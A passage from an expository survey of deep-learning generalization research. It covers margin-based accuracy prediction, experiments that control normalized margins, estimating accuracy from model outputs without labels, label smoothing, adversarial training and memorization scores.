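| Margin | Mean of eight tasks | Mean of the four final tasks | Lowest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, restricted directions | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Input, all directions | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
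| First hidden layer | 0.51 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| All hidden layers | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The final tasks are the fairer test, because Mouton and colleagues developed their method on the other four tasks. On the final tasks, the restricted margins had an average competition score of 27.03, compared with 22.92 for the winning entry. This is good evidence that a margin can predict test accuracy without a fitted regression.

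The restricted margins were less reliable when depth varied. In the first CIFAR-10 task, networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six each showed a clear relationship between margin and accuracy, but it differed between the two groups. The same margin may therefore indicate different accuracy in a shallow network than in a deep one. The method also did poorly on a set of networks without batch normalization, where τ was only 0.23.

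*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that errors in the linear approximation can change how margins rank a set of networks. It also finds that hidden margins often predict generalization when ordinary input margins do not, but are harder to calibrate.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, asked whether measures stay stable when a change in training barely affects test error. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and computed the path norm with and without dividing by the margin. With the Adam optimizer, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from around 0.1 to between 100,000 and a million. The same change reversed how both measures responded to wrong labels.

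The measures also kept changing after the network had fitted every training label. The path norm divided by the margin fell under gradient descent with momentum and rose under Adam, while test error stayed about the same. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies the growth of the logits. Dividing by the margin was therefore not enough to cancel the growth of the weights. These results apply to measures based on weight norms, whereas the layer distances of the 2018 method use the spread of the activations.

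A measure that predicts the generalization gap on new images from the training source may not predict the gap on images from other sources. *Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) describes 200 training runs of a network that detects photographs assembled from parts of others. The runs with the highest accuracy on new images from the training source also had the largest drops in accuracy on images from other sources.

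In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) compared generalization measures on clean CIFAR-10 test images and on corrupted or slightly perturbed versions. They trained three kinds of convolutional network with many settings and included the inverse output margin among the measures. Measures that worked well on clean images did not reliably work well on altered ones. Measures of sharpness and of sensitivity to input changes were among the best for choosing a network with a small generalization gap on altered images, but the results depended on the architecture.

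Nakai and colleagues caution that a network with a smaller gap can be less accurate. A network with 70% accuracy on training images and 65% on altered images has a smaller gap than one with 100% and 80%, but is less accurate on both. Their main analysis largely avoids this problem by including only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69, so these networks misclassify at most about 1.4% of their training examples.

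## Experiments that set the margin and watch test accuracy

Most of the studies so far checked whether networks with larger margins generalized better, but a shared cause can produce such a correlation. When Bartlett and colleagues replaced true labels with random ones, normalized margins shrank and the network had nothing useful to learn. The random labels could have caused both the small margins and the poor test accuracy, even if margins have no effect on accuracy. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) tested whether margins affect accuracy in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* by setting the margin themselves and then measuring test accuracy.

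### How to set the margin

Log loss does not let a researcher choose the margin, because the logits keep growing. Farhang and colleagues used a different procedure for fully connected ReLU networks:

1. Scale every input to the same length, the square root of its number of values. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its length becomes 28.
2. Train with the squared loss (f(x) − αy)², where f(x) is the network's output and α is the target margin. With two classes, the network has one output and y is +1 or −1. With ten classes, y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. In both cases, an example with zero loss has a margin of exactly α.
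3. After every training step, rescale each layer's weights so that their Frobenius norm equals the square root of the number of units in the layer.

They defined the normalized margin as the raw margin divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms and the input's length, with constants that make it equal to the raw margin under this procedure. So if the training loss reaches zero, every training example has a normalized margin of α.

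The third step fixes the norms, so a network cannot reach a larger target margin just by scaling up its weights and has to compute a function that differs in more than scale.

The procedure controls the spectrally normalized margins of Bartlett and colleagues only loosely. In a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 units, it fixes the Frobenius norm at 70.7, but the spectral norm can be anywhere from 1 to 70.7.

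### Reversing the order of the margins

Farhang and colleagues trained five-layer networks with 5,000 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images, using either true or random labels. They did this once without constraining the weights and once with the full procedure.

| Weights | Target margin, true labels | Target margin, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Larger spectrally normalized margins |
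|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1 | 10 | 81% | 8.3% | true labels |
| Constrained | 1 | 100 | 81% | 10% | random labels |

(The paper's appendix gives 88% instead of 81% for the unconstrained network with true labels.)

The unconstrained networks reproduced the earlier result. With constrained weights and a target of 100, the random-label network had the larger normalized margins, but its test accuracy stayed at chance. The two settings also used different optimizers, so the change of target may not be the only reason for the reversal, but the constrained pair is a counterexample either way.

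The reversal is consistent with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, which only gives an upper bound on test error. No classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on new images with random labels, so the bound for the random-label network must be at least about 90%. The true-label network has smaller normalized margins, so its bound is at least as high, although its test error is only 19%.

### Twin networks

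Farhang and colleagues also built pairs of networks with nearly the same normalized margins but different test accuracy. For one pair, they trained two-layer networks on the same 500 correctly labelled MNIST images with the same target margin, but trained one of the networks to also fit 1,000 images with random labels. The two margin distributions on the 500 shared images largely overlapped, but test accuracy was 81% for the network trained only on correct labels and 35% for the other. Someone with only those 500 images could not tell from the margins that one network had also fitted random labels.

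That pair had different training sets, which could explain the difference in accuracy. A further study therefore kept the training set the same and changed the method of finding the weights. The researchers drew random weights for a seven-layer network until it correctly classified five MNIST images of zeros and ones. They trained a second network with gradients until its outputs on those five images matched the first network's to within 0.004%. They repeated this 1,000 times at each of eight widths. At some widths, the two kinds of network had significantly different mean test accuracy. The difference also appeared with other pairs of digits and with dogs and ships from CIFAR-10.

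The training sets were tiny because random search quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. A classifier that guesses at random fits five two-class labels once in 32 tries, but fits 32 labels only once in about four billion tries.

Later work disagrees about how much the training method matters. Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, found that random search matched the test accuracy of stochastic gradient descent closely on small training sets. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the similarity to the initial weights. When the training set was 16 images of zeros and sevens, random search averaged 82.8% test accuracy. Gradient descent averaged 83.6% with the large initial weights that Chiang et al. used and 96.3% with better ones. Large initial weights produce large logits, so the loss and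 its gradient become tiny as soon as the network fits the labels, and training effectively stops while the normalized margins are still small.

Peleg and Hein also stopped gradient descent after one epoch, when the networks' normalized losses were similar to those of networks found by random search. They computed these losses from margins divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input. Among networks with similar normalized losses, those trained by gradient descent were still more accurate on average. This supports the twin result with a different normalization and a slightly larger training set.

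The advantage of gradient descent may shrink with more data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied small networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They used a method from statistical physics, rather than random search, to estimate the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit a training set. The table gives the results for their smallest network on MNIST.

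| Training images | Most common accuracy | Gradient descent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The difference also generally shrank for the other networks and for Fashion-MNIST, though not at every step. Pakman and colleagues did not match the margins, so part of the difference may come from gradient descent finding larger margins. Their results are still a reason for caution about applying the five-image study to ordinary training sets.

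### A setup where larger margins raised accuracy

The same procedure also gave a positive result. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) had found that networks with very large initial weights can fit their training set perfectly and still perform at chance on test data. Farhang and colleagues suspected that normalized margin was involved, because larger weights make the normalized margin smaller if the target margin stays the same.

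They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images with true labels and ran three experiments:

- They varied the scale of the initial weights and kept the target margin at 1.
- They varied the target margin and kept the initial scale fixed, without constraining the weights during training.
- They used the full procedure to vary the normalized margin directly.

In all three experiments, networks with larger normalized margins tended to have higher test accuracy. When Farhang and colleagues plotted accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the layers' norms, the three curves nearly coincided. Normalized margin therefore accounts for most of the effect of both initial scale and target margin in this setup. The third experiment is the strongest evidence because only the target changed, while the weight norms stayed fixed throughout training.

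Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, found a similar pattern. They rescaled a network's weights to a chosen total norm after every training step. On MNIST, increasing this norm above its standard value left training error low but raised test error. The targets were 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, so a larger norm meant a smaller normalized margin. When the norm was too small, the networks could not fit the training data, and training and test losses both rose. This suggests that raising the target margin helps only up to a point.

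### The Gaussian-process explanation

Farhang and colleagues explain the positive result with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A fully connected network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its layers widen.

Suppose there are two classes, and keep only the functions whose output on every training example is γ or −γ, depending on the label. At a new input, the outputs of these functions follow a normal distribution with

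mean = γC₁  and  variance = σ^(2L)C₂.

Here σ is the scale of the random weights and L is the number of layers. C₁ depends on the new input and on the training images and their labels, and C₂ depends only on the images. Neither depends on γ or σ. The sign of the output decides the class, so what matters is the mean divided by the standard deviation:

(γ/σ^L) × C₁/√C₂.

The factor γ/σ^L acts as the normalized margin. Increasing it makes the random variation smaller relative to the mean. Averaging m independent functions has a similar effect, because it divides the variance by m and so multiplies the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation by √m.

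For example, if the ratio is 0.5 in favour of the correct class, a single function is right with probability 69%. Quadrupling the normalized margin raises the ratio to 2 and the probability to 98%. Averaging 16 functions with the original margin has the same effect.

The formula is also consistent with the counterexamples with random labels. If all the training labels are random, the sign of C₁ is unrelated to the true class, so a larger margin makes predictions more consistent but no more accurate. Adding 1,000 randomly labelled images changes C₁ and C₂ but not the normalized margin. However, the model does not include a training method, so it cannot explain why gradient descent and random search give different accuracy at the same margin.

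To test the model, Farhang and colleagues trained five-layer networks to classify MNIST digits as even or odd, with target margins from 0.001 to 10. They averaged the outputs of networks trained on the same 1,000 images. Accuracy rose with both the number of networks and the target margin, and single networks with large margins were as accurate as averages of many networks with small margins. The accuracy curves closely resembled those for functions drawn from the Gaussian process.

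*Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (Bernstein, Farhang and Yue, 2021), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, had found a similar match. It compared one large-margin network with the majority vote of 501 small-margin networks on the same even-or-odd task. The two had nearly the same test error, and both did better than a typical small-margin network. These tests support the model for wide, fully connected networks on one simple task, but they don't show that it holds for convolutional networks or harder datasets.

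The model also implies that disagreement among several trained networks can be a poor measure of uncertainty. If every network has a large normalized margin, they may all learn nearly the same function and agree even where they are wrong. Farhang and colleagues suggest training such networks with small margins instead.

### Whether the margin itself is the cause

Changing the target margin can also change how a network learns. With squared loss, multiplying the output by a constant c has the same effect as dividing the target by c, apart from the overall size of the loss:

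(c·f(x) − y)² = c²(f(x) − y/c)².

A small target margin is therefore equivalent to a large output multiplier. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) showed that with a large multiplier, the weights barely move from their starting values because small changes are enough to fit the labels. In this regime, called lazy training, the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. With a small multiplier, the weights move further and the network learns new features. Better features could explain why a larger target margin raised accuracy.

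Some evidence fits this account. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) attributes the effect of weight scale on final test loss mainly to how far training departs from the lazy regime. *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* (2023) trained fully connected networks on 1,024 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. Their test error was lowest with a small multiplier, which agrees with the positive result but does not show whether the margin or the features lowered the error.

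Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks generally did better with lazy training, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better when they learned features. A larger target margin may therefore not help every network. However, Geiger and colleagues subtracted each network's initial output from its predictions. This removes some of the random variation that, according to the Gaussian-process model, harms small-margin networks, so their result does not directly test the model.

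Side effects of this kind are a general problem for experiments that intervene during training. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) altered networks' internal representations while controlling the weight norm. According to the paper, the intervention may also have changed the gradients and the optimizer's internal state. Farhang and colleagues' experiments show that setting a larger target can raise accuracy, but the gain may come from something other than the margin.

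### When to compare the margins of two networks

Comparing normalized margins is most informative when two networks have the same architecture, training data and optimizer, the labels are reliable, and the networks differ mainly in the scale of their weights. The network with the larger normalized margins is then more likely to have higher test accuracy. The car-and-bird networks of Banburski and colleagues met these conditions, and the groups with larger average normalized margins had higher average test accuracy. The comparison is of little use if the labels differ in quality, if one network may have trained on extra data, or if someone chose the target margins separately for each network.

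Comparing margins across optimizers is also risky because which network appears to have the larger margin can depend on the choice of norm. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), normalized gradient descent produced the largest margins relative to the Euclidean norm of the weights. Adam and a related optimizer produced the largest margins relative to the largest single weight, and Muon did so for a norm based on the spectral norms of the weight matrices.

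The same problem arises with networks of different widths. Peleg and Hein grouped networks from random search by normalized loss and compared widths within each group. Wider networks were more accurate when they normalized by the product of the Frobenius norms, but less accurate when they normalized by sensitivity to the input. When they averaged over all the networks that fitted the training set, which requires no normalization, accuracy hardly changed with width. One reason for the conflict is that the Frobenius norm can grow with the size of a matrix even if the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector, does not. The 100-by-100 identity matrix, for example, has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of 10.

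## Judging a finished model from its outputs on test data alone

People often download a trained model, or receive one from another organization, without its training data or training accuracy. They may still want to know how much it overfitted, partly because overfitted models tend to reveal more about their training examples. They can't use normalized margins or loss gaps, because both require the training set.

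The simplest remaining option is to run the model on labelled test examples and average the true-class probability or logit. In *Quantifying Overfitting*, Rezaei and Sabokrou (2023) tried this on 11 ResNet-18 networks they trained on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of epochs, with and without data augmentation and dropout. The last column of the table shows their alternative, a score based on angles.

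| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Mean true-class probability | Mean true-class logit | Angle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 94.78% | 5.21 | 0.891 | 7.88 | 32.32 |
| 2 | 100.00% | 84.04% | 15.96 | 0.808 | 7.47 | 67.27 |
| 3 | 97.73% | 92.42% | 5.31 | 0.865 | 8.09 | 34.17 |
| 4 | 97.69% | 90.06% | 7.63 | 0.837 | 9.53 | 51.47 |
| 5 | 95.75% | 90.02% | 5.73 | 0.838 | 9.16 | 41.04 |
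| 6 | 95.66% | 88.67% | 6.99 | 0.836 | 9.71 | 50.92 |
| 7 | 91.68% | 88.87% | 2.81 | 0.824 | 7.29 | 36.62 |
| 8 | 86.31% | 84.24% | 2.07 | 0.783 | 7.61 | 51.54 |
| 9 | 82.77% | 82.52% | 0.25 | 0.778 | 6.28 | 41.60 |
| 10 | 82.52% | 80.31% | 2.21 | 0.779 | 7.50 | 52.02 |
| 11 | 79.77% | 79.52% | 0.25 | 0.798 | 6.55 | 43.68 |

Models 1 and 2 both fit almost every training label. Model 2's gap is three times Model 1's, but its mean logit is slightly lower. Models 2 and 10 have nearly the same mean logit, but their gaps are 15.96 and 2.21 points, respectively.

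The next table gives Pearson correlations calculated from these published figures. A value of 1 or −1 means the points lie on a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Quantity | Correlation with test accuracy | Correlation with the gap | Correlation with the gap, without model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean true-class probability | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Mean true-class logit | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
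| Angle score | −0.51 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Test accuracy | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.78 |

The mean probability tracks the gap about as well as test accuracy does, so it adds almost nothing once the accuracy is known. The mean logit tracks the gap very well only if model 2 is excluded. Model 2 is the only severely overfitted network in the group, yet its mean logit is below average. In the other ten networks, a closer fit to the training set generally came with larger logits, higher test accuracy and a larger gap. Eleven networks are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely.

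### Why test outputs follow accuracy

The mean true-class probability is a weighted average over correct and incorrect predictions:

mean = accuracy × (mean on correct predictions) + (1 − accuracy) × (mean on incorrect predictions).

Suppose the true-class probability averages 0.95 on correct predictions and 0.15 on incorrect ones. The overall mean is then 0.87 at 90% test accuracy and 0.79 at 80%. Because the mean is calculated only from test accuracy and these two averages, training accuracy can affect it only indirectly, for example if fitting the training set more closely also makes the network more confident on new images.

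Models 2 and 8, for example, have similar test accuracies, 84.04% and 84.24%, and their mean probabilities differ by only 0.024. But model 2 fits all of its training set, while model 8 fits only 86.31%. This difference in training accuracy accounts for nearly all of the difference between their generalization gaps.

Test accuracy sets an upper limit on the gap between training and test accuracy, because training accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For model 1 the limit is 5.22 points, almost exactly its actual gap. For model 9 the limit is 17.48 points, but the actual gap is 0.25.

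### Angles between features and class weights

Rezaei and Sabokrou's alternative uses the network's last layer. This layer receives a list of numbers, called features, and computes each class's logit as the dot product of the features and that class's weight vector. A dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so measuring only the angle removes the effect of the lengths.

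The method averages two angles over the test examples:

- α is the angle between the features and the weight vector of the true class.
- β is the angle between the features and the null space of the other classes' weights. The null space contains every feature vector that would give all of those classes a logit of zero. The method counts this angle as negative.

The overfitting score is α + β, and a higher score is supposed to mean more overfitting. For model 2 it is 78.82 − 11.55 = 67.27 degrees. The rationale is that a network that has not overfitted aligns its features with the true class but also keeps some relation to the other classes, since a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. The direction of the effect is not entirely clear, because the paper also suggests that overfitted networks have an α close to zero, yet model 2 has the largest α of all 11 models.

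The score correlates with the gap at 0.59, better than the mean probability or logit, but without model 2 the correlation among the other ten networks is only 0.03. On CIFAR-100, where Rezaei and Sabokrou used only misclassified images, the correlation, again calculated from their tables, is 0.96 for six MobileNetV2 networks but 0.29 for five ResNet-50 networks. Two ResNet-34 networks have nearly the same scores, 58.23 and 58.70, but gaps of 34.03 and 10.96 points.

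The same score can also mean different things on different datasets. One network trained on SVHN scored 65.65, close to model 2's score, although it was 2.44 points more accurate on test images than on training images. The angles can change even when every prediction stays the same. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the directions of the weight vectors, but it adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't affect the softmax output.

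A second score from the same angles did better at a different task, predicting accuracy on altered test images, such as blurred or rotated ones. The score is the sum of α and the size of β, each divided by its largest value in the group. Across the 11 networks, it correlates with accuracy on altered images at 0.90, or 0.84 without model 2, compared with 0.76 for ordinary test accuracy. The angles may therefore be more useful for measuring robustness to altered images than for measuring overfitting.

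### Estimating accuracy without labels

All the measures above require labelled test examples. Often the only data available are unlabelled inputs from where the model will be used, and separate research estimates accuracy from the model's outputs on them.

A model's average confidence on new data is the most direct estimate of its accuracy there. The two are equal if the model is calibrated on that data. Most models are overconfident on unfamiliar data, so the estimate is usually too high.

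Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed a correction called difference of confidences. It takes the model's accuracy on a labelled validation set and subtracts the drop in mean confidence from that set to the new data. This cancels any overconfidence that is the same on both datasets.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence. The method picks a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the validation accuracy. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of new examples above the same threshold. This estimate is correct when there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, so the threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones.

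For example, suppose a model classifies seven of ten validation examples correctly, with these confidences:

- Validation: 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.41
- New data: 0.98, 0.93, 0.85, 0.72, 0.64, 0.55, 0.52, 0.47, 0.40, 0.33

Average confidence on the new data gives an accuracy estimate of 64%. Mean confidence fell 15 points, from 79% on the validation data to 64% on the new data. Difference of confidences subtracts that drop from the validation accuracy of 70%, which gives 55%. Seven validation examples and four of the ten new ones lie above a threshold of 0.70, so average thresholded confidence gives 40%.

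The first two estimates depend on the scale of the logits. The third depends only on how the examples rank by confidence, and rescaling the logits can change that ranking only if there are more than two classes.

### Accuracy estimates under distribution shift

Distribution shift means the new data come from a different source than the training data. Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many kinds of shift. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points. Living-17 sorts ImageNet animals into 17 broad groups. "New subgroups" means the test images show kinds of animal absent from training.

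| Shift | Average confidence, raw | Average confidence, after temperature scaling | Difference of confidences, after scaling | Thresholded confidence, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 16.50 | 11.91 | 11.08 | 4.25 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.13 | 6.02 | 5.76 | 2.17 |
| Living-17, same subgroups | 18.32 | 10.46 | 10.14 | 3.95 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 35.67 | 26.11 | 25.73 | 14.49 |

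Temperature scaling on the validation data cut the error of average confidence by two thirds on natural ImageNet shifts, so much of that error came from the scale of the logits. It helped less on new subgroups, where every method had large errors.

Guillory and colleagues found an even harder case in ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its makers chose because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. Average confidence differed from the true accuracy by 47.6 points. A version of difference of confidences that uses a regression fitted to artificial corruptions was off by 38.9 points. On more ordinary natural shifts, the two methods were off by 9.2 and 5.0 points, respectively.

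No method can be reliable for every shift, because the new inputs do not reveal how labels go with them. Garg and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the shift or the classifier, accuracy on the new data cannot be determined even from complete knowledge of the source data and the new inputs. Suppose more of a clinic's X-rays look like pneumonia than before. More of its patients may be ill, in which case a borderline image is now more likely to show pneumonia. Or the mix of images may have changed while any given image is as likely to show pneumonia as it was before. The two cases can produce the same images, and therefore the same outputs, with different accuracies. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that collecting more unlabelled inputs does not resolve this.

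Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, consider both confidence and how widely predictions spread over the classes, since a model facing unfamiliar data may confidently assign most of it to a few classes. Their preferred measure is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of a table with one row of softmax values per example. It is large when predictions are both confident and varied. Across four groups of test sets, it accounted on average for 98% of the variation in a model's accuracy, compared with 86% for average confidence and 89% for thresholded confidence.

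The nuclear norm became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others, while average confidence stayed closely related to accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that confidence-based estimates are also less reliable on imbalanced data, which are common in medicine. Both can be true, because an estimate can rise and fall with accuracy and still be consistently too high.

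Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use a second model, CLIP, trained on a large and varied collection of captioned images. Their method adjusts CLIP's temperature so that its predictions are close to those of the tested model, then combines the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. It then measures how well the tested model agrees with the combination and applies a threshold, as Garg and colleagues do.

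Across 18 test sets, the new method had an average error of 6.53 points, compared with 8.45 for thresholded confidence, 12.30 for average confidence and 12.70 for difference of confidences. But it was the most accurate method on only six of the 18. On shifted handwritten digits, its error was 12.42 points, while that of average confidence was 1.97. Someone without labels cannot be sure which method suits their data.

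### From estimated accuracy to a gap

Even a perfect estimate of test accuracy is not enough to determine the generalization gap, because the gap also depends on training accuracy. Models 2 and 8 would get nearly the same estimate. Assuming a training accuracy of 100% gives only an upper limit on the gap.

If the supplier reports training accuracy, subtracting the estimated accuracy on the new data gives a gap, but the estimate's error can be as large as the gap. Ten of the 11 ResNet-18 networks have gaps below 8 points, and an average estimation error of 5 points is good for many shifts. The new data must also come from the same source as the training data, or the difference will include the effect of the shift as well as overfitting. For example, a network that is equally accurate on training and test photographs may still do badly on sketches.

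Difference of confidences and thresholded confidence require labelled validation data from the original source, which the recipient of a model may not have. Average confidence does not need these data, but it is the estimate most sensitive to logit scale.

### Label smoothing

The scale of a model's outputs also depends on the training method. Label smoothing, which is standard in many training recipes, replaces the usual targets of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With K classes and a smoothing strength s, the labelled class gets a target of 1 − s + s/K and every other class gets s/K. For ten classes and s = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01.

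Log loss against these targets is lowest when the softmax values match them. The labelled class's logit then exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. A larger gap would increase the loss, whereas ordinary log loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Two networks could have the same training and test accuracy while one has a typical confidence of 0.91 and the other 0.999. Focal loss also lowers confidence, but through a different mechanism.

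Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analysed this effect for linear classifiers and a wider family of penalties on the logits. Each example's loss is lowest at a finite logit, and training gathers the logits around that value. In their simulations, adding a small penalty changed the direction of the weight vector, which determines accuracy. Strengthening the penalty further greatly changed the vector's length but hardly changed its direction. For language models, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) likewise describes label smoothing as a penalty on differences between logits.

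The effect is more than a uniform rescaling. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, calculated how much label smoothing adds to the downward push on the top logit during training:

extra push = s × (probability that the prediction is correct − 1/K).

With s = 0.1 and ten classes, label smoothing lowers the target confidence by 0.085 for a prediction that is 95% likely to be correct and by 0.03 for one that is 40% likely. This narrows the gap between them, which makes confidence worse at telling good predictions from bad ones. A single temperature cannot fully reverse the effect because the reduction differs between examples.

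Xia and colleagues tested this on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same classes, and examined the most confident 10% of predictions. Without label smoothing, 1.2% of those on photographs and 6.4% of those on sketches were wrong. With smoothing of s = 0.1, the figures were 2.3% and 17.8%, even though smoothing lowered the error rate over all the images. Dividing each example's logits by a measure of their overall size largely corrected the confidence ranking in smoothed networks and made little difference in those trained without smoothing.

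### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attacks by training it on images with small changes chosen to increase its loss. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-18 networks trained with and without it. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks correctly classified 94.5% of unaltered test images but none under attack. The adversarially trained networks correctly classified 74.0% of unaltered images and 41.5% under attack.

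The adversarially trained networks had much smaller top logits, and the gap between the top two logits was often close to zero and seldom above five. Some of this probably reflects their lower accuracy, since a network that makes more mistakes should have lower confidence. But Seguin and colleagues also derived the shrinkage from a mathematical model of the training method, in which attacks do the most harm to examples with large gaps.

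Late in training, the top logits on training images became large and fairly symmetrically distributed, while those on test images stayed mostly small, with a long upper tail. Small logits on test images therefore don't show that such a network has avoided overfitting, because someone with only the test outputs can't see how they differ from the training outputs.

Ordinary and adversarially trained networks were also confident about different images. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by confidence and counted those whose positions in two networks' rankings differed by more than half the length of the list. This happened for 11.8% of images between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, but only about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. Rescaling the logits to the same average size would therefore not make the two kinds of network comparable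 image by image.

### Ranking models trained in different ways

Deng and colleagues tested how well scores computed from model outputs, without labels, rank a large pool of ImageNet models by accuracy. The models had different architectures and training methods. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set built to resemble the original, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.994 for thresholded confidence, 0.709 for average confidence, and −0.230 for a score based on the log-sum-exp of the raw logits.

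Thresholded confidence probably did so well because it sets each model's threshold from that model's own validation accuracy, which removes most differences in scale between models. The method requires the validation data to resemble the new data. On a shifted set of tissue slides for detecting tumours, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.111, compared with 0.772 for the nuclear norm.

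## Finding memorized examples from one model's outputs

One pass over the training set is enough to compute a network's confidence, log loss and margin on every example, but the standard measure of memorization requires training thousands of extra networks. Once a network has fitted every training label, its outputs predict that measure only roughly. Outputs recorded during training are more informative, especially about wrong labels.

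### The memorization score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorization score of an example i in a training set S as

P(correct on i after training on S) − P(correct on i after training on S without i).

"Correct" means predicting the label given in the training set, even if that label is wrong. The probabilities are taken over the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose 98% of networks trained with an unusual photograph of a bee classify it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do. The photograph's score is the difference, 0.78. For a typical bee photograph, the two rates might be 99% and 97%, giving a score of 0.02.

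The average memorization score over a training set matches the generalization gap. Accuracy on examples in the training set is training accuracy, and accuracy on examples left out is, on average, test accuracy, because the networks have never seen them. A training method with 100% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy therefore has an average memorization score of about 0.25. The gap doesn't show which examples have high scores.

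Estimating the scores directly would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples, because each example needs its own set of networks trained without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used the same networks for all the examples:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set.
2. Train a network on it and record which examples in the full training set it classifies correctly.
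3. Repeat this 4,000 times for CIFAR-100, or 2,000 times for ImageNet.
4. For each example, take the accuracy of the networks that trained on it and subtract the accuracy of those that did not.

Each CIFAR-100 image is in about 2,800 of the subsets and missing from about 1,200, so the standard error of its score is at most 0.017. Larger subsets would be closer to the full training set, but each image would then be missing from fewer of them.

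On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. Images with scores near one were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. The score can miss memorization. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* describes two very similar images that resemble nothing else in their class. Leaving out either one changes little because the other remains, so both get low scores even if the network memorized them.

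### Why memorizing rare examples can help

Feldman's explanation is that each class contains many subpopulations, such as different bird species photographed in different settings. A few are common, but the many rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data. Many of these rare subpopulations have only one example in the training set. If a network cannot infer that example's label from the rest of the data, it has to memorize the label to do well on similar new images.

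Some of these single examples are outliers that will almost never recur, and memorizing them brings no real benefit. But one example is not enough to tell an outlier from a member of a rare but useful subpopulation, so a learner has to memorize the outliers too in order to memorize the useful examples.

Feldman calculated how much error increases without memorization for 50,000 training examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

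The argument does not cover mislabelled images from common subpopulations, because the other examples reveal their correct class and memorizing the wrong label can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also cautions that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

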